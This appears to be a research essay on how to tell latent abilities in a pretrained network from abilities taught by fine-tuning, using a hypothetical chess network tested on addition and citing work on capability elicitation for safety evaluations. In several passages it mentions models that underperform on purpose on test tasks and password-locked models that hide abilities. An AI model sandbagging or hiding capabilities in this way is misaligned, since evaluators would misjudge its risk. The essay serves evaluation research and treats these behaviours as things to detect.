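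The positive control shows whether this has happened. If it has, the tester can switch to a head with fewer outputs, or to a harder task that a fresh network needs more examples to learn. The tester can also try the same kind of head on something the chess network almost certainly represents, such as the number of white pieces.

### What a negative result can claim

Suppose the chess network has never beaten the best control, even though the tester has tried both input formats, three kinds of head, a range of learning rates and up to 3,000 sums. This result puts an upper bound on what those methods can get out of the network with that much data and computing, but the network may be able to do more.

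The post on GPT-3.5's chess argues that this difference matters in practice. Once many people can fine-tune a model, they will together try far more formats than its evaluators did, and someone may find one that works much better. A second commenter on *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* agreed that nobody should treat a single fine-tuning run as an upper bound, but thought that a serious effort at fine-tuning might still bring out abilities more efficiently than a serious effort at prompting.

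A negative result is therefore stronger evidence when the tester tried hard and the same procedure could find abilities known to be there. Imagined results for the chess network show how this works. If it learned to count pieces from a few examples and learned the secret code as fast as a fresh network, but learned sums no better than a fresh network in either format, it would be reasonable to conclude that someone with a similar budget could not easily bring out a hidden ability to add.

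## How large must the gap be to count as evidence?

There seems to be no published data multiplier above which an ability counts as latent. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, counts a model as capable of a task if, among other possibilities, fine-tuning can get it to do the task with "a much smaller quantity of data than used in pre-training". By that standard, nearly any successful fine-tuning reveals a capability. Ruoss and colleagues trained their model on 10 million games, so even the 3,000 sums that a fresh network needs are a tiny amount by comparison. The definition also requires the technique to use latent capabilities rather than add new ones, which assumes that the tester can already tell the two apart.

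*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures how long a program has to be to bring a model to a given score. Its researchers saw no principled way to choose a cut-off for length or score, so they studied the whole trade-off between the two. Donoway and colleagues give figures for the bits per trained weight at which a small adapter falls behind full fine-tuning, but these are not thresholds for how far ahead of a fresh model a pretrained one should be.

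A fixed multiplier would not work, because the multiplier changes with the target score, the task, the model's size and the choice of network to train from scratch.

Even a network that adds perfectly could fall short of a fixed threshold. In the two-digit test, the new head will almost never output a sum that has not appeared as a training answer. It takes about 430 randomly drawn examples for the training answers to cover 90 per cent of new questions, so the chess network needs about that many to reach 90 per cent accuracy, however well it adds. If the fresh network reaches 90 per cent with 3,000 examples, the multiplier can't exceed about 7. For the smaller fresh network, which needed only 600, the limit is about 1.4.

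The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. The chess network could have a very large multiplier on the secret code for the white king's square because a fresh network might need many thousands of positions to learn to find the king.

The size of the gap therefore means little until the tester knows what else could have produced it. Four criteria help, but each has a weakness.

### What remains after the control

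The first criterion is the chess network's lead over the control with unrelated pretraining. The control needs 2,000 examples to reach 80 per cent on the invented three-digit sums. Suppose it needs 5,000 to reach 90 per cent. The table splits the chess network's multiplier over the fresh network into a generic factor, which the control shares, and a factor specific to the chess network.

| Score | Chess network | Control | Fresh network | Generic factor | Specific factor |
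|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 5,000 | 16,000 | 3.2 | 1.25 |

(These curves require a head that outputs the sum digit by digit. With one row for each of the 1,999 possible sums, even a perfect adder would need about 2,800 random examples to reach 80 per cent.)

If each average score is uncertain by 2 points either way, the specific factor of 4 at 80 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 6.3, so the lead there is real. The factor of 1.25 at 90 per cent could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2, so there may be no lead.

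Even a lead over several different controls may be due to chance. If the tester trains five controls, and chess is one more kind of unrelated pretraining, the chess network still has one chance in six of learning fastest. It would take 19 controls to reduce that to one in twenty. Few testers can train that many, so they also have to look at the size of the lead. If five controls all need between 2,000 and 2,600 examples, a network that needs 500 is clearly different. If the controls need anywhere from 2,000 to 30,000, that network's lead could still be due to chance.

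The positive control shows how large the specific factor could have been. If a model that can certainly add needs 400 examples with the same kind of head, an existing ability reduces the number of examples by a factor of 5 relative to the control, and the chess network's factor of 4 is close to that maximum. If the positive control needs only 40 examples, the maximum is 50, and a factor of 4 looks more like the effect of some useful features than of an existing ability. This comparison is fair only if the positive control's own fresh version learns about as fast as the chess network's.

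The chess network could beat every unrelated control without having a latent ability to add, because chess may have taught it reusable features, such as a representation of the size of numbers, but not addition. The tester can check this by pretraining another network on that feature alone, for example by having it report which of the two counters is larger. If this network reaches 80 per cent with 550 examples, the representation of size explains nearly all of the chess network's lead.

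### How many bits the labels carry

The second criterion is whether the training labels contain enough information to teach the task. A label chosen from k possible answers carries at most log₂ k bits, so n labels carry at most

n × log₂ k bits

For three-digit sums, k is 1,999 and each label carries at most about 11 bits, so the chess network's 500 labels carry at most about 5,500 bits. Suppose the tester measures the excess description length (EDL) of the fresh network and finds that it learned 30,000 bits of generalisable information to reach the same score. The chess network could not have got that much from its labels. Either pretraining supplied the rest, or the chess network uses a method of addition that requires less information.

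The fresh network's 30,000 bits are an upper estimate of what addition requires, and probably a very high one. A simple regression that learns a number for each digit needs only 55 well-chosen sums here, and their labels carry about 600 bits. The chess network received nine times as much, so this criterion can't rule out that the examples taught it to add.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* runs into the same difficulty. It defines the information a model contains about a task as

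information in the model = shortest program without the model − shortest program with the model

where both programs have to reach the same score. No procedure can compute either length in general. Researchers can estimate the second from above by finding a short program that works, but the first is much harder to estimate, so they could not measure the difference. If they subtracted one upper estimate from another, the result might be too high or too low.

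The questions provide information as well as the labels. The regression needs only 55 sums because someone chose them well, and that choice is a kind of teaching too. A language model that trains on the text of the questions and the answers can learn from both. But a network that only has to choose between a few rules it already knows takes in much less information than its labels could carry.

This criterion is much stronger when the task is a collection of arbitrary facts. Ten labels from the secret code carry at most 60 of its 384 bits, and guessing the code for any other square would succeed once in 64 tries. If a network gives the right code for most of the other 54 squares after training on ten labels, it must have already been exposed to the code, either in pretraining or through a leak.

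A small added program can also be persuasive evidence of hidden ability for skills that nobody could describe briefly. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* found that a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 characters of plain text) was enough to raise the pretrained language model Olmo3-32B from below 30 per cent to 72.2 per cent on school maths problems. To solve such problems by itself, a program this short would have to interpret English as well as do arithmetic. Nobody can prove that this is impossible, but it is far more likely that the model supplied most of what was needed. This reasoning doesn't carry over to addition, which a very short program can do by itself.

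### Answers that the examples never covered

The third criterion is whether the pretrained network gets the parts of the task right that the training examples don't help with. A network that has learned only from the examples should do worst on those parts. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, mentions this as a way to elicit an ability without teaching it. If the training and test tasks are too similar, the model may just learn the skill during training. For instance, the essay suggests that even GPT-2 could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appears in its prompt.

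For two-digit addition, the tester could train only on sums where the units don't carry, such as 42 + 37, and test on sums where they do, such as 47 + 35. There are 5,500 questions of the first kind and 4,500 of the second. The training questions cover every answer from 0 to 189, so the head can learn nearly every row it needs. The tester drops the 45 test questions with larger answers, which leaves 4,455. Adding each column separately gives the right answer to every training question, so someone who had seen only those questions might reasonably conclude that addition always works that way.

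If the chess network gets the carries right and the fresh one doesn't, the chess weights contributed something that the examples did not, but it may not have been addition. If the body represents each number as a quantity, a head that learns to add the two quantities will handle carries automatically, because carrying is only a feature of how people write numbers. The network pretrained to compare counters should therefore get the same test. If it fails on carries and the chess network succeeds, the case for latent addition is much stronger.

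A failure on the part of the test that the training questions didn't cover is weaker evidence than a success, because the more the test questions differ from the training questions, the more ways there are to fail that have nothing to do with ability. Redwood Research makes the related point that models that underperform on purpose might do so only on the test tasks, where training has not discouraged it. A chess network wouldn't underperform on purpose, but its new head may still have overfitted to sums without carries.

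### The shape of the curve

If the body can already add, we might expect the score to jump as soon as the head is connected. If the body has to learn addition from the examples, the score might instead rise gradually, or stay flat for a long time and then rise. EDL follows different patterns for elicitation and teaching, which gives this fourth criterion some support.

With a new head, however, even a network that adds perfectly can have a gradual curve. The table gives the highest expected score on unseen two-digit addition problems for a network that never chooses an answer missing from its random training examples.

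| Training examples | Highest expected score |
|---|---|
| 30 | 18% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 300 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

No network with this head could score higher than this, so the lack of a sudden jump would not show that the network was learning to add bit by bit. The useful measure is how close the chess network comes to this limit. A score of 45 per cent after 100 examples would be impressive, because the network would be right almost every time the head allowed it to be.

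A jump alone doesn't prove a hidden ability either, because Lee and colleagues saw one in transformers that learned addition from scratch. An early jump is better evidence than a late one, but "early" can only be judged against the controls, so this criterion partly repeats the first. It is mainly useful for identifying cases where two networks reach the target score with similar amounts of data but in different ways.

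### From a gap to a probability

To turn a gap into a probability, the tester needs to know how often gaps of that size occur when the ability is present and how often they occur when it is absent. The ratio of these two frequencies is the *likelihood ratio*, and it says how much the result should change one's mind:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose a specific factor of at least 4 appears in 60 per cent of networks known to have the ability and 5 per cent of networks known to lack it. The likelihood ratio is then 60 ÷ 5 = 12. If the tester initially gave latent addition a probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, finding a factor that large raises the odds to 12 to 9, a probability of 57 per cent. If the factor is below 4, the likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 95, and the probability falls to about 4 per cent.

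The same calculation with other invented frequencies shows how the size of the gap matters:

| Specific factor is at least | Ability present | Ability absent | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 20% |
| 4 | 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% |
| 8 | 30% | 1% | 30 | 77% |

A large gap is good evidence because networks without the ability rarely show one. If unrelated pretraining often produces an eightfold gap on a task, an eightfold gap on that task would be no evidence of the ability.

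The starting odds matter as much as the test. Someone who gives latent addition in a chess network a 1 in 100 chance should end up at only 11 per cent after seeing a factor of 12. That seems right to me for such a surprising claim, and it is a reason to seek more than one kind of evidence. If a second test with a ratio of 12 were independent of the first, the tester who started at 10 per cent would reach 94 per cent. But the four criteria are not independent. The size of the gap and the shape of the curve come from the same training runs, and a network that represents numbers well could satisfy three of the criteria without being able to add.

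The frequencies must come from networks whose abilities are known. For language models, the cases where the ability is present can be models with deliberately hidden abilities, like those in *The Elicitation Game*. For chess, a tester could train several networks on chess and addition together, with a separate head for each, and then delete the addition head. The cases where the ability is absent should include the networks pretrained only to compare numbers, as well as those pretrained on copying or brackets. Otherwise the test will seem better at ruling out reusable features than it is.

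This is a lot of work, and small samples make the likelihood ratio very uncertain. With 20 networks of each kind, frequencies of 60 and 5 per cent mean that 12 networks with the ability and 1 without it showed the gap. If one more network without the ability had shown it, the likelihood ratio would be 6 instead of 12, and the probability would fall from 57 to 40 per cent.

Artificial cases may also differ from natural ones. Redwood Research points out that developers have deliberately designed all the models in such stress tests to underperform, and a model that underperforms for some other reason might respond differently to training. Redwood suggests that a few varied examples would largely address this concern, but notes that even with more examples, such a test can only check for abilities that researchers already know how to bring out. In the chess case, a network trained to add through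 its own head has probably learned to do it more cleanly than one that picked it up by accident. The 60 per cent would then be too high for accidental abilities, and either result, a gap or no gap, would be weaker evidence of whether the network has the ability.

### Is there a real boundary between latent and taught?

All of this assumes that "latent" and "taught" are different things. Researchers take roughly three views of this.

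On the first view, teaching and elicitation are distinct regimes. *Bits That Count* provides the best argument for this view, reporting a large difference in information between the two. In its experiments, training the model on a related skill first turned teaching into elicitation, so the difference is more than a correlation.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* gives a theoretical reason to expect a boundary between eliciting an ability and creating one. It treats fine-tuning as multiplying the probability of each answer by some factor. If a model already gives the right answer once in 1,000 tries, a factor of 500 makes it right half the time. As the original probability approaches zero, the factor needed grows without limit, and it no longer makes sense to say that training has only strengthened an existing ability.

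But a language model gives some probability to every possible string of tokens, so strictly speaking no answer is out of reach. The paper therefore defines the boundary by what a model can produce in practice, given a way of sampling answers, a way of judging them and a budget. An answer that turns up once in 1,000 tries is out of reach with a budget of ten tries but within reach with 10,000. The paper also describes four regimes instead of two, with rare answers and answers that require a long chain of unlikely steps in between, so the boundary looks more like a scale.

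*Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) tests whether fine-tuning only makes existing answers more probable. If it does, the original model should catch up when it gets enough attempts at each question. On chemistry problems, a fine-tuned version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct stayed well ahead up to a very large number of attempts, and the paper concludes that it had gained fundamentally stronger capabilities. But a password-locked model could give the same result, because without the password it might almost never answer correctly, however often the tester asks, even though it has the ability. The test is also unreliable for short answers, since a network that picks one of 199 sums at random has a 92 per cent chance of hitting the right one within 500 attempts.

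The second view is that latent and taught abilities are the ends of a continuum. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* best supports this view, because the information a model needs depends so much on the target score. On the school maths problems, programs of a few thousand bits took Olmo3-32B most of the way to its best score. The smaller SmolLM3 kept improving until the programs reached about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes). Between these amounts, there is no obvious point where elicitation stops and teaching begins.

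Individual facts show the same gradation. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to match medical terms with their official identifiers. The model already had some latent knowledge of certain terms. Of these, it learned the ones with more latent knowledge earlier, mostly between the fourth and eighth passes through the data, and at a higher peak rate. The paper tentatively suggests that a weak association already existed for these terms and training only had to strengthen it. It argues for treating the learning of a fact as a matter of speed instead of something that either happens or doesn't.

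An ability may be either present or absent even if the number of examples needed to train it varies continuously. A network body that adds perfectly may need hundreds of examples because its new output head is hard to train, while one that cannot add at all may need only 55 if it represents digits in a suitable way. Judged by the number of examples, the second would seem closer to having a latent ability to add, though only the first has it. I find this argument convincing for addition, where it is fairly clear what having the ability would mean, but less so for something like mathematical reasoning, which probably consists of many parts that a model can have in any combination.

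On the third view, the distinction doesn't matter and evaluators should only ask how hard the ability is to obtain, since a person harmed by a system has no reason to care whether its ability was latent. Redwood Research defines a capability as an upper bound on the score a model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular setting. This definition doesn't mention what is inside the model. Henderson and colleagues likewise judge a block by whether an attacker would rather start from scratch.

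This view also implies that the multiplier's importance depends on how many examples a fresh network needs. If a fresh network can learn something dangerous from 3,000 easily collected examples, a chess network that needs only 300 adds little to the danger. But the same factor of ten may determine whether anyone can do it at all when the fresh network needs 10 million examples and the pretrained one needs a million. I think the third view is mostly right for deciding whether to release a particular model.

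Its weakness is that nobody can measure how much effort every possible method would take. Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably can't assemble a team of testers that represents the whole research community, whose methods keep improving. An evaluator therefore has to predict the effort that untested methods would take, and it helps to know whether the ability was latent in the model or taught by the training examples. A latent ability might become available with little effort, through a better head or a cleverer prompt, and may also appear on related tasks, whereas if the examples taught the ability, the next attacker still has to collect them.

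### What each result allows a tester to claim

How strong a claim the tester can reasonably make depends on which explanations they have ruled out. In the table, "feature control" means the network pretrained only to compare the two counters. The table's claims about chess assume that no test questions leaked into pretraining.

| Result | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| The chess network learns faster than the fresh one, and there are no other comparisons | The chess weights are a better starting point than random ones |
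| It has a large multiplier over the fresh network but none over the best unrelated control | Pretraining helps with this task, whatever its subject |
| It beats every unrelated control at 80 per cent accuracy but not at 90 | Something learned from chess helps to reach moderate scores |
| It beats the unrelated controls but not the feature control | Chess taught it to represent the size of numbers |
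| It beats the feature control but fails on carries after training without them | Chess supplied further useful features, but there is no good evidence of latent addition |
| It beats the feature control, gets the carries right and learns about as fast as the head allows | Latent addition is a serious possibility, and how probable it is depends on the starting odds |
| The same, and such results are rare in networks known to lack the ability | Latent addition is probable, unless it was very improbable to begin with |
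| On a task made of arbitrary facts, it gives many right answers that its labels could not have contained | It had met those facts before fine-tuning |
| It has no advantage over the controls, but the positive control does | These methods did not bring out an ability to add with this much data |
| Neither it nor the positive control has an advantage | None, because the test could not have detected the ability |
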